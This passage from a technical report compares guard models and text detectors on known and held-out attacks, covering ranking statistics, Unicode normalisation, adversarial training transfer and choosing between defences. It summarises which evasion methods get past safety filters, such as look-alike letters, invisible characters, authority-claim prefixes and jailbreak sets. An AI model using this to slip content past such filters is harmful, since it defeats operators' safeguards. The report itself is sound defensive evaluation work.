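|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.3 and Qwen3Guard | 13.1 points | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 7.7 points | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3 and WildGuard | 5.4 points | 5.8 | 0.9 |

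On the new set, only the difference between Granite-Guardian-3.3 and Qwen3Guard is distinguishable from chance by the usual standard of at least 1.96 standard errors. On the published prompts, Qwen3Guard leads WildGuard by 3.2 standard errors and Granite-Guardian-3.3 by 4.9, so the uncertainty about the reversal comes mainly from the new set. Even if the three models were equally good, they would end up in exactly the reverse order one time in six.

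The samples aren't independent, though, because every model was tested on the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each prompt instead of comparing two averages. (This is Evan Miller of Anthropic, not the Miller of *Accuracy on the Line*.) Two models usually do well or badly on many of the same prompts, and those prompts don't help show which model is better. Pairing the results by prompt removes this shared variation, so it usually gives a smaller standard error from the same data.

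McNemar's test does this for right-or-wrong verdicts. It ignores every prompt that both models judged correctly or both judged wrongly. If b is the number of prompts that only the first model got right, and c the number that only the second got right, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In this invented example, the totals match the real ones, which were 49 correct for Qwen3Guard and 68 for Granite-Guardian-3.3:

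| | Granite-Guardian-3.3 right | Granite-Guardian-3.3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard right | 39 | 10 |
| Qwen3Guard wrong | 29 | 67 |

The statistic is (10 − 29)² / 39, or 9.3, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The published totals fix the difference at 19 prompts, but the number of disagreements could be anything from 19 to 117, so the statistic could be as high as 19.0 or as low as 3.1, which isn't significant.

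Young ran McNemar's test, and every comparison with Qwen3Guard was significant. The tests, however, covered all 1,445 prompts, nine tenths of which were already published. They confirm Qwen3Guard's lead on the combined set but don't establish the ranking on the new prompts.

### Correcting for many pairs

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two significant differences by chance. Young applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below 0.0011. The three models above form only three pairs, so their limit is 0.017.

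On the independent-sample calculation, the difference between Granite-Guardian-3.3 and Qwen3Guard has a p-value of 0.022, which is above even the more lenient limit. The invented paired result, with a p-value of 0.002, would pass if corrected for three pairs but fail if corrected for 45. The correction should count every pair the tester looked at before choosing which to discuss. A tester who names a single pair before seeing any results needs no correction.

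*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses Holm's method, which is less strict than Bonferroni's but still controls the chance of any false finding. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Chandrahas applied it to published scores for nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight differences between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, and the largest of these three was 1.3 points. Only overall scores were public, so the analysis could not pair the verdicts and was probably too cautious, but it covered almost a hundred times as many questions as Young's new set.

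### Why the winner tends to fall on the next test

The model with the highest score on a test is usually both good and lucky. Its luck doesn't carry over, so its score tends to fall on fresh questions. This is called the winner's curse, and it can occur even on a private test that nobody has trained on.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, split the tasks in each of 14 language-model benchmarks in half. They used one half to pick the leaderboard winner and the other to score it again. The winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points. On one programming benchmark with 500 tasks, they estimate that the top score of 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high. In 2025, new records on that benchmark typically beat the old record by 0.8 points.

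This effect is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall. The model's score on 1,300 published prompts has a standard error of 0.8 points. Even if all ten models had been equally good, the top score would have been only about 1.2 points too high on average. Luck in the first test also can't explain a reversal on its own, because the winner's lead would shrink on the second test but the winner wouldn't fall behind.

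The winner's curse matters more for whichever model scores highest on the new prompts. If the three comparable models were equally good on those prompts, then with a standard error of about 4 points, the highest score would be 3 or 4 points too high on average. An operator who chose Granite-Guardian-3.3 for its 46.9% should therefore expect a somewhat lower score on another set of similar attacks.

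### The families are the real sample

All of these standard errors assume that the 145 prompts are independent, but prompts in the same category share a method, so a model that misses one business pretext will probably miss others.

This effect was strong on the 28 business prompts. Young reports an error rate of 96.8% on them across all models combined. The best model, LlamaGuard-3-1B, caught 25%, or seven prompts, so all the other models together gave only one or two correct verdicts. For most of these models, the 28 prompts gave little more information than two or three would have.

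Statisticians describe this with the within-category correlation, ρ. It is 0 if prompts in one category have no more in common than prompts from different categories, and 1 if a model gets all of a category right or none of it. With m prompts in each category, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give an average with the same variance.

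Young's nine categories average about 16 prompts. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 15.1 × 0.2, or about 4.0, so the 145 prompts carry as much information as about 36 independent prompts. Allowing for the large differences in category size lowers that to about 25.

No one has published ρ for these prompts, so 0.2 is only an illustration. A comparison also depends on how strongly the differences between two models correlate within a category, which may be less than the correlation in either model's own verdicts. The next table shows how much this matters for Granite-Guardian-3.3's lead over Qwen3Guard, using the real category sizes:

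| ρ | Effective number of prompts | Lead in standard errors, unpaired | Lead in standard errors, invented paired data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 65 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the unpaired result non-significant and the paired one borderline. The reversal may well be real, but the published figures don't rule out chance. Qwen3Guard's own fall from 91.0% to 33.8% is much harder to attribute to chance, because even with only 25 effective prompts it would be a drop of about six standard errors.

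Corrections of this size are not unusual. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was 3.05 times as large when it allowed for questions sharing a passage. On a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

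The usual remedy is to calculate the error from whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument* repeatedly draws random samples of complete questions, each with all its paraphrases, rather than individual paraphrases. A tester of text filters could sample attack families the same way, but nine families are too few for the method to be reliable. A rougher check is to count the families in which each defence does better. If two defences were equally good, one of them would win at least eight of the nine families only about 4% of the time, so it would take at least eight wins to be fairly convincing.

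Clustering also weakens the evidence from a perfect score. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, if the tests are approximately independent. By the same formula, a filter that blocked all of 145 independent attacks would have a miss rate below about 2%, with 95% confidence. If those attacks provided only as much information as 36 independent ones, the limit would be about 8%.

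### How many prompts and families a test needs

Miller also gives a formula for choosing the number of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 7.85 × V / δ² independent prompts, where V is the variance of the difference between the two models on a single prompt.

To detect the 7.7-point difference between WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, the test would need roughly 620 prompts if their verdicts were unrelated, because V would be about 0.47. If they disagreed on only 27% of prompts, as in the invented table, V would be 0.26 and the test would need about 350. Young's new set has 145 prompts, before any allowance for categories.

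Writing more prompts in the same nine categories would not solve the problem, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of categories divided by ρ, which is 45 if ρ is 0.2. Matching 350 independent prompts would take 126 categories with five prompts each, or 630 prompts in all. Few testers can find 126 distinct methods of attack. It is more realistic to use as many categories as possible, keep them about the same size and accept that only large differences will be detectable.

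### Doubts about the labels and the verdicts

More prompts wouldn't help if the labels were wrong. Some of Young's example attacks look harmless. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks a shop for a refund after the deadline because the customer's grandmother has died. A shop's chatbot might have to refuse the refund, but a general guard model has no reason to block the request. Two annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts (kappa 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows they applied the same standard, but the guard models' designers may have intended a different one.

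The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists the kinds of content Qwen3Guard is supposed to block, and late refunds are not among them. The model also has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. Operators can count this label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On one public set of prompts, the 8B model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Young doesn't state how the study counted "controversial". If the study counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would suffer most on borderline prompts, and many of the new prompts are borderline.

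Unreadable answers may cause a similar problem for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. The main results imply that it missed 50% of harmful prompts, but the error analysis gives a figure of only 12.5%. Perhaps the main results count unreadable answers as errors and the error analysis leaves them out. Young found that this model sometimes replied to a prompt instead of classifying it, but only in 11.1% of cases, too few to explain the whole difference. If this explanation is right, an operator who blocked every prompt with an unreadable verdict would get a recall of 87.5% rather than the apparent 50%. The false-positive rate would still be about 34%.

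Some models may also not have run as their designers intended. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts in Young's study, but the Qwen Team reports an F1 score of 99.0 for it on HarmBench's harmful requests. Different prompts could explain this, since Young's harmful set consists mostly of jailbreaks. Young did test seven versions of the instructions given to guard models. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points across them, enough to change the rankings in the middle of the table, and Qwen3Guard's by only 1.0. But one point is about 14 of the 1,445 prompts, and if all of those were in the new set, Qwen3Guard's score on that set would have moved by 10 points.

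Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack he expected to work, because he wrote them himself. This probably lowered every model's score, but it needn't have changed their order unless he kept the drafts that got past one particular model.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the published prompts, but accepts that the study can't prove it. The Qwen Team doesn't list the sources of its training data, so outsiders can't check. The new prompts may also be harder, and without a copy of the model trained on similar prompts, nobody can separate difficulty from novelty. The Qwen Team did pair harmful requests with harmless ones worded almost identically, to discourage shortcuts. This makes reliance on single words a less obvious explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut.

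Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse. A table of right and wrong verdicts, with a category code for each prompt, would reveal nothing to an attacker. Anyone could use it to run McNemar's test on the new prompts and measure the correlation within categories.

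## Which kinds of defence carry over to unseen attacks

Every defence depends to some degree on the attacks its designers knew about. A normaliser can only undo alterations that someone wrote a rule for, and adversarial training can only train a filter on attacks that someone collected. General detectors, which model ordinary text or classify it by meaning, don't need examples of attacks, though their designers usually check them on a few. How a defence depends on known attacks should predict which held-out attacks it can handle, and recent test results are mostly consistent with this.

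### Input normalisation

A normaliser can look up each character in a table or apply one rule to a whole class of characters. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, do both for a detector of machine-written text. A hand-made table replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary Latin ones, and a rule deletes every character that the Unicode character standard classes as a format character, including the invisible ones. The rule should also work on an invisible character that no attacker has used yet, if it belongs to that class. The table works only on the characters listed in it, and neither method helps against a paraphrase.

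The researchers tried normalising the training texts, the texts being scored, both or neither. They tested each version on 672,000 texts from RAID, a benchmark of machine-written text with eleven kinds of alteration. The false-positive rate was 1%:

| Training texts | Texts being scored | Recall, all texts | Recall, unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | As received | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| As received | As received | 93.8% | 97.2% |
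| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| As received | Normalised | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Normalising the texts being scored raised recall whether or not the detector had been trained on normalised texts. Normalising the training texts lowered recall by 14 points when the detector scored texts as received and by 2 points when it scored normalised texts.

The loss occurs because RAID contains each text in its original form and under each alteration. Look-alike letters, invisible characters and extra spaces change only the characters, so normalising turns those copies back into the original, and the usual deduplication step then deletes them. This reduced a sample of 1,892 training texts to 1,223. The detector lost all its examples of three attacks. It also had fewer texts to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

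A detector trained on normalised text has seen no look-alike letters, invisible characters or extra spaces, so running it on unnormalised text is an accidental held-out test. In that test, it caught 11.1% of texts with look-alike letters and 1.1% of those with invisible characters. A detector trained on examples of both caught 85.8% and 73.8%. Extra spaces barely lowered recall, although the training data lacked them too, so an attack missing from the training data isn't always a weak point. The effect may depend on how much an alteration changes the tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. Look-alike letters increased the number of tokens about fourfold, and extra spaces probably change them much less.

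With examples in training and normalised scoring, recall on both difficult alterations rose to 97.0%, the same as on unaltered text. Performance fell slightly, by 0.09 to 0.24 points, on nine of the twelve categories (eleven alterations plus unaltered text). Normalising made no difference on two other collections that contain no character tricks. It also doesn't help with paraphrases, where recall ranged from 75.9% to 90.4% across all the versions tested.

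Normalising the text also works for Fast-DetectGPT, a very different detector that uses the probabilities a language model gives to words instead of a trained classifier. It raised the detector's AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 on invisible characters and from 0.683 to 0.873 on look-alike letters, and hardly changed it on anything else.

Normalisation carries over well from one detector to another, but these results don't show that it carries over to new alterations. The 97.0% is recall on known attacks, because the labelled part of RAID, which anyone can train on, contains the same alterations as the hidden test, and the normaliser's rules target them directly.

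Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, report a similar gain for a Polish safety filter. A training-free step that undoes disguises before scoring raised the average F1 score on altered text by 6.9 points and cut the number of changed verdicts by two thirds. If the same people choose the alterations and write the code that reverses them, such a gain may show only that the code works. Górski and colleagues had already chosen four kinds of alteration for the filter's training: changed accents, digits for letters, typing errors and look-alike characters. If the test used the same four, it has this problem. To avoid it, someone who hasn't read the reversal code should write the test alterations.

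### Normalisation compared with adversarial training

The middle two rows of the *DeBERTa-ConPara* table come close to a direct comparison between training on altered examples and normalising the text. The detector in the second row relies on altered examples in its training. The detector in the third row was trained without the three alterations that normalising fully reverses, and relies on the normaliser to remove them. Overall recall is 93.8% in the second row and 94.5% in the third. This difference is too small to show which version is better, because each was trained only once and one configuration's recall varied by 10.7 points across three random seeds.

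Normalisation is clearly better than training on examples against look-alike letters and invisible characters. It restores the original text exactly, so recall should equal the 95.4% on unaltered text, compared with 85.8% and 73.8% for training on examples. But a defence that relies on normalisation alone can fail badly. If an attacker finds a look-alike letter that isn't in the lookup table, the altered text reaches a detector that has never trained on such text. This is much like the first row of the results table, where recall on look-alike letters was 11.1%. A detector that had trained on other look-alikes might still catch some of the altered text.

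In the table, combining the two defences gains only about two or three points over either alone, because both were built for the attacks in the test. The gain could be larger on an attack that one of them misses, which seems the best reason to use both. The *DeBERTa-ConPara* experiment does not show this, though, because it included no character alteration that was missing from both the normaliser and the training data.

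### Training on one alteration and testing on the others

Adversarial training can only work if the filter's input still contains something to learn from. In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl and colleagues found that it helped hate-speech detectors against some alterations. It did not help word-based detectors handle removed spaces, because they read a sentence without spaces as one long unknown word. Detectors that read characters held up better.

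Modern language models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, which partly solves this problem. Mady and colleagues found that look-alike letters produced more pieces but no unknown ones in any of three models. Training on altered text can therefore teach these models something about that alteration, though not necessarily about others.

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on one alteration at a time and tested each version on nine. (This is Hankun Kang of Wuhan University, not the Kang of the 2019 image study.) The versions did well on the alteration used in training and much worse on the others, often no better than chance. An earlier paper by the same group, *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), gives the figures for this experiment.

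Seven of the alterations change words in a comment. The other two leave the comment alone and put other text in front of it, either a claim to be an authority or unrelated words. Half the comments are toxic, so guessing gives 50%. The harmless comments carry the same alterations as the toxic ones, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing that a text has been altered. Each row is a detector, each column is a test, and the numbers are accuracy in per cent:

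| Trained on | Insert | Repeat | Swap | Remove | Look-alike | Mask | Abbreviate | Authority | Distract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 81 | 74 | 61 | 62 | 72 | 78 | 69 | 50 | 50 |
| Repeat | 50 | 84 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Swap | 52 | 51 | 86 | 80 | 53 | 63 | 73 | 50 | 50 |
| Remove | 80 | 60 | 81 | 85 | 72 | 80 | 72 | 50 | 50 |
| Look-alike | 54 | 68 | 64 | 67 | 81 | 57 | 61 | 51 | 50 |
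| Mask | 74 | 76 | 73 | 71 | 74 | 84 | 71 | 50 | 50 |
| Abbreviate | 58 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 69 | 73 | 80 | 50 | 51 |
| Authority | 51 | 54 | 65 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 54 | 93 | 90 |
| Distract | 51 | 58 | 56 | 62 | 51 | 53 | 55 | 92 | 91 |

Detectors averaged 85% accuracy on the alteration used in training and 62% on the other eight, but results on those eight varied widely. Training on removed characters carried over well to inserted, swapped and masked characters, with 80% or 81% accuracy on each. Training on repeated characters did not carry over to any of the other alterations. This difference could not be predicted from the two detectors' accuracy on the alterations they were trained on, which was 84% for repeated characters and within one point of that for removed characters.

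Transfer between two attacks can also work in only one direction. A detector trained on removed characters scores 80% on inserted ones, but one trained on inserted characters scores 62% on removed ones. How hard a holdout is therefore depends on which attack is in the training data, so a tester can't measure it with a single "distance" between the two.

The two alterations that add text in front, claims of authority and unrelated words, form a separate group. A detector trained on either one scores at least 90% on the other, but none of the seven detectors trained on altered words scores above 51% on either. A tester who held out only the claims of authority would therefore report excellent generalisation, while holding out both would make the same method look useless.

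Even among the altered words, which defence does better depends on the alteration tested. The detector trained on insertions scores 78% on masked letters, compared with 73% for the one trained on abbreviations, but 61% on swapped letters, compared with 80%. Neither detector was trained on masked or swapped letters.

An accuracy of exactly 50% on a balanced test suggests that the detector gave almost every text the same label. This may be partly because the threshold was poorly set, and resetting it on altered harmless text might reduce the problem. The paper reports only accuracy, so the failures may look more complete than they are. The texts are also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only altered comments that had fooled existing detectors.

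### More attacks or more of the same

A single BERT detector trained on all nine alterations averaged 86%, slightly better than nine separate specialists on their own alterations. Training on many attacks therefore doesn't have to weaken a filter on any of them, but with no alteration held out, the result doesn't measure performance on unseen attacks. *ContiGuard*'s own method, which updates a detector as each new alteration appears, has the same limitation because its 86.5% average was measured after training on all nine.

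*ContiGuard* includes one test on outside data, a collection called NoisyHate made up of toxic comments that people had disguised themselves. The method scored higher there than on the researchers' own alterations, probably because the human disguises were milder. It also did better on NoisyHate after training on only 20% to 60% of the artificial examples than after training on all of them.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* shows a similar pattern. Mady and colleagues retrained their best detector on the whole labelled part of RAID, which gave it about six times as many attacked examples. Recall on RAID's hidden test rose from 96.6% to 97.1%. Recall on MAGE, a separate collection of machine-written text, fell from 92.0% to 88.6%, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. This isn't a held-out attack test, because MAGE contains new text rather than a new attack. But in both studies, adding examples of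 familiar alterations stopped helping on outside text well before all the examples had been used.

Training on character alterations may also do little for attacks that work through phrasing. Górski and colleagues tested three language models, each trained with and without altered examples, on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 Polish prompts written mostly as commands to a chatbot. With the altered examples, the average F1 score went from 0.601 to 0.611 for one model, from 0.282 to 0.269 for another and from 0.158 to 0.211 for the third. These were early runs with thresholds chosen on the test set, and one of the five categories has very few examples, so the small changes could easily be noise.

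They made more progress by writing new training prompts in Gadzi Język's commanding style. This is sensible for a product, but it meant that the benchmark's style was no longer unseen. They also used the benchmark to choose their best model, and they disclose both.

Instead of collecting more examples, developers can pay people to find new ones. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to reject story completions in which someone gets hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the filter missed, and the team added these to its training data. Afterwards, contractors took 44 minutes on average to find a new failure instead of 20, or 26 instead of 13 with a tool that helped them search. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as robustness to the attacks they trained on. Their test is still closer to an adaptive one than a fixed set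 of texts would be, because the contractors could try whatever they liked. The later cross-table shows how unevenly protection spreads from one method to another, which an average search time can't show.

Adversarial training may still generalise in some cases. PACT kept its lead over other defences after its designers removed the tested attack from training, but the training still included a closely related attack.

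### How unseen were TaeBench's attacks?

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) report a much better result in *TaeBench*. They ran 25 attack recipes against toxicity filters and kept about 265,000 altered comments that had fooled a filter and passed checks for toxicity and natural wording. They then trained filters on some of these comments. This reduced the share of altered toxic comments missed by a filter built from DistilBERT, a small language model, from 75.0% to 14.6%. The paper describes this as robustness to unseen attacks.

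The test used comments the filter hadn't seen, but the same 25 recipes produced both the training and test attacks. The paper doesn't report holding any recipe out of training. Twenty of the 25 are variants of a single method, so holding out one of those would still have been a mild test. In this report's terms, the 14.6% corresponds to an in-distribution recall of 85.4%.

The starting figure of 75.0% is also higher than a typical filter's would be, because the recipes searched for alterations that fooled three particular models, two of them DistilBERT filters. Another DistilBERT filter trained on the same comments is likely to share their mistakes, but it no longer does after retraining. An attacker would run the recipes again on the retrained filter, and *TaeBench* does not report results for that.

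A bigger problem is what happened to harmless text. The researchers also made altered harmless comments, chosen because they fooled a filter into calling them toxic. The last column is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of toxic and harmless texts judged correctly, and 50% is chance:

| Filter | Added to the training data | Attacks missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
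|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Nothing | 75.0% | 56.4% | 34.3% |
| DistilBERT | Attacks | 14.6% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| DistilBERT | Attacks and as many altered harmless texts | 16.3% | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| detoxify | Nothing | 54.3% | 1.6% | 72.1% |
| detoxify | Attacks | 23.3% | 23.0% | 76.9% |
| detoxify | Attacks and as many altered harmless texts | 22.9% | 4.0% | 86.6% |

After training on attacks alone, both filters flagged far more of the altered harmless comments. They had apparently learned to treat alteration as a sign of toxicity, which is the role of the trace in the two-signal model. Adding altered harmless texts, repeated to match the number of attacks, removed most of this effect for detoxify and hardly changed the share of attacks missed. These harmless texts are deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't estimate false positives in ordinary traffic. But an operator whose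 users often misspell words would have good reason to worry about the filters trained on attacks alone.

A proper held-out test would be easy to run on the same data, because each text is labelled with the recipe that made it. A tester could train on the recipes that replace words and test on those that change characters, then do the reverse. Both the training and test sets should include altered harmless texts.

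*GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, by Dugan and colleagues, describes a 2025 shared task on machine-written text that has the same limitation. Teams built detectors for RAID, and the winners caught 97.7% of the altered texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. Every team had access to the attack code, so it could generate as many training examples as it wanted. The result shows that detectors can learn to recognise many known alterations at once, which wasn't obvious beforehand.

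High scores on RAID say less about other kinds of rewriting. Mady and colleagues downloaded every detector on RAID's public leaderboard that had released its weights and tried it on HC3-SI, in which ChatGPT had summarised, translated or paraphrased human texts:

| Detector | Recall on RAID, 5% false positives | Balanced accuracy on HC3-SI |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | 99.8% | 66.9% |
| ADAL | 96.3% | 44.9% |
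| TMR | 95.8% | 55.9% |
| ModernBERT | 94.1% | 52.5% |

Three of these four are close to chance. Their thresholds were fixed in advance, so some of the loss may come from misplaced thresholds rather than an inability to tell the texts apart. The researchers' own detector scored 99.0% and 83.5%, but it had the advantage of training on other ChatGPT answers from the same project.

### General detectors

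A general detector should depend less on which attacks were used in training. A detector that classifies text by its meaning should still recognise a disguised insult, and one that models ordinary text should flag a strange alteration even if nobody has used it before. Both kinds work only if the detector can still interpret the altered text, and character alterations target that ability.

Fast-DetectGPT was never trained on an attack, yet its AUROC on text with invisible characters was only 0.604 until a normaliser removed them. An alteration that breaks words into odd pieces changes the statistics the detector measures.

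Adding such statistics to a trained detector isn't a reliable safeguard either. Mady and colleagues added 30 measures of predictability, repetition, readability and style to their detector. On RAID, they lowered recall in all four combinations of training and scoring. With normalisation at both stages, recall on poetry fell from 87.9% to 38.1%. The measures lowered recall by 23 points on one outside collection and raised it by about three points on another, so their effect on new text is hard to predict.

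Filters that judge meaning did somewhat better on some attacks, but they also lost a lot of accuracy. *ContiGuard* reports that GPT-4o mini classified 85.8% of the original comments correctly and 69.5% of the altered ones. The model was more useful for helping a trained detector decide. When it gave the detector each comment's likely meaning and clues to its toxicity, average accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 82.0% without them. The detector had trained on every alteration in this test, so the 4.5-point gain may not carry over to a new one.

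Zhu and colleagues tried four released detectors on altered comments from *TaeBench*. None was trained on this collection, although their designers may have known similar attacks:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| detoxify (public release) | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 8.9% | 60.3% |

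NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest attacks but also flagged most of the altered harmless comments. Llama Guard did the opposite. As tested, both use a language model to judge meaning, so the method alone doesn't determine how a detector responds to an unfamiliar alteration. Their false-positive rates are so different that the table can't show which one better separates toxic from harmless text.

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) compared 15 defences against jailbreaks and found that simple baselines could compete with many of the specialised ones on attacks outside their training data. Fomin's later comparison of a simple probe with PromptGuard 2 shows that such a result can depend on whether the defences are compared at the same false-positive rate.

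### Different winners on different alterations

Kang and colleagues ran several commercial services on the same altered comments as their BERT detectors, which allows a comparison between adversarial training and general detectors. The first column is the BERT version trained on removed characters, which had the best average of the nine. The other eight alterations were all new to it. For the commercial services, their status is unknown. The numbers are again accuracy in per cent:

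| Test | BERT trained on removed characters | Perspective API | OpenAI Moderation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 80 | 77 | 66 | 69 |
| Repeat | 60 | 65 | 52 | 75 |
| Swap | 81 | 70 | 61 | 61 |
| Look-alike | 72 | 65 | 51 | 76 |
| Mask | 80 | 63 | 59 | 58 |
| Abbreviate | 72 | 51 | 51 | 45 |
| Authority | 50 | 66 | 84 | 56 |
| Distract | 50 | 64 | 81 | 50 |
| Average | 68 | 65 | 63 | 61 |

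The BERT detector is most accurate on four alterations, ChatGPT on two, and OpenAI Moderation on the two that add text in front. Perspective API leads on none, but its average accuracy is second highest, after BERT's.

BERT has the higher average, but it does no better than guessing when attackers add text in front of a comment, so its average would be a poor reason to choose it if such attacks were likely. OpenAI Moderation has the opposite weakness, performing well when the toxic words are intact but dropping to about 51% on look-alike letters and abbreviations.

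The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general detectors, since the researchers kept only altered comments that had fooled existing detectors. This probably lowered the three commercial detectors' scores and may exaggerate BERT's lead on altered words. The selection can't explain BERT's failure on added text, where OpenAI Moderation did much better on comments chosen the same way.

No kind of defence works best against every held-out attack in these studies. Normalisation works best against character alterations that its rules cover, but it doesn't help against paraphrases or added text. Adversarial training also helps against some related alterations, though the score on known attacks can't be used to predict which ones. General detectors can handle added text that defeats a narrowly trained filter, but they often fail when the words themselves are disguised. These weaknesses are different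 enough to be a reason for combining the defences, although none of these studies tests all three together on an attack that was new to each of them.

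## Choosing a defence from the known-attack and held-out results

If one defence has higher recall on both known and held-out attacks at the same false-positive rate, an operator should choose it. If the ranking reverses between known and held-out attacks, the choice depends on which attacks the operator expects and how much harm each would do.

### The break-even share

Let p be the share of future attacks that resemble the held-out one, with the rest resembling the known attack. Then:

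expected recall = (1 − p) × in-distribution recall + p × held-out recall

In the two-signal model, A's recall is 94.3% on the known attack and 23.4% on the held-out one, while B's is 56.9% on both. If a fraction p of future attacks resemble the held-out one and the rest resemble the known one, A's expected recall is 94.3 − 70.9p. This equals B's 56.9 when p is 37.4/70.9, or about 53%, so A is the better choice only if p is lower than that.

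When one defence leads on known attacks and another leads on held-out attacks, the break-even share of held-out attacks is the first defence's lead divided by the sum of the two leads, here 37.4/(37.4 + 33.5). In Young's comparison of guard models, Qwen3Guard led Granite-Guardian-3.3 by about 8 points of estimated recall on published prompts and trailed by about 14 on new ones, so they break even at 8/22, or 36%. But the 14-point lead has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 25 points even if the new prompts are independent, so the break-even share could be anywhere from 24% to 75%.

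An operator may also be able to run both defences and block a text if either flags it. Suppose A and B each get a stricter threshold of 2.576, which blocks 0.5% of harmless texts. Together they block at most 1%, the same as either filter alone at its old threshold. At the new threshold, A still catches 90.8% of known attacks and B still catches 47.0% of held-out ones, so the pair must do at least that well:

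| Share p like the held-out attack | A | B | Both, stricter thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 57% | at least 91% |
| 20% | 80% | 57% | at least 82% |
| 53% | 57% | 57% | at least 68% |
| 80% | 38% | 57% | at least 56% |
| 100% | 23% | 57% | at least 47% |

The pair beats A when p is above about 13% and beats B when p is below about 77%. The pair is a good choice for an operator who is unsure of p and can run both filters.

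Operators can estimate p from their own records by calculating the share of last quarter's confirmed attacks that used a method the filter wasn't trained on. This estimate will usually be too low, because the records leave out unnoticed attacks and filters are more likely to miss attacks that use new methods.

### When attacks do unequal harm

The calculation so far treats every missed attack as equally bad. Suppose instead that missing an attack like the held-out one does h times as much harm as missing a known one. The two defences then do equal harm when p/(1 − p) = 37.4/(33.5h):

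| Harm of a missed held-out attack, relative to a known one | Break-even share p |
|---|---|
| One third | 77% |
| Equal | 53% |
| 3 times | 27% |
| 10 times | 10% |

There are two reasons to expect h to be above 1 for a guard model. The developers of the language model behind the filter may have trained it to refuse well-known jailbreaks, in which case a known attack that gets past the filter often achieves nothing. People who develop new attacks may also have more serious aims than people who copy old ones. But h can also be below 1, for example if the known attack is a fraud that costs the operator money every day.

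### Average recall or worst-family recall

With several held-out families, the operator needs some way to combine the results. Fomin tested a small neural network alongside the raw and autoencoder probes, on the same left-out datasets. All three blocked about 7% of the texts in the harmless datasets. This table shows their recall on the six datasets that contain only attacks, which stand in for families here:

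| Left-out dataset | Attacks | Raw probe | Autoencoder probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8% | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8% | 36.2% | 44.8% |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4% | 58.4% | 45.8% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4% | 65.2% | 84.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8% | 41.9% | 45.6% |
| Average of the six | | 73.2% | 65.8% | 69.6% |
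| Worst of the six | | 42.8% | 36.2% | 44.8% |

The raw probe has the best average, but the neural network has the best worst case and beats the raw probe on four of the six datasets.

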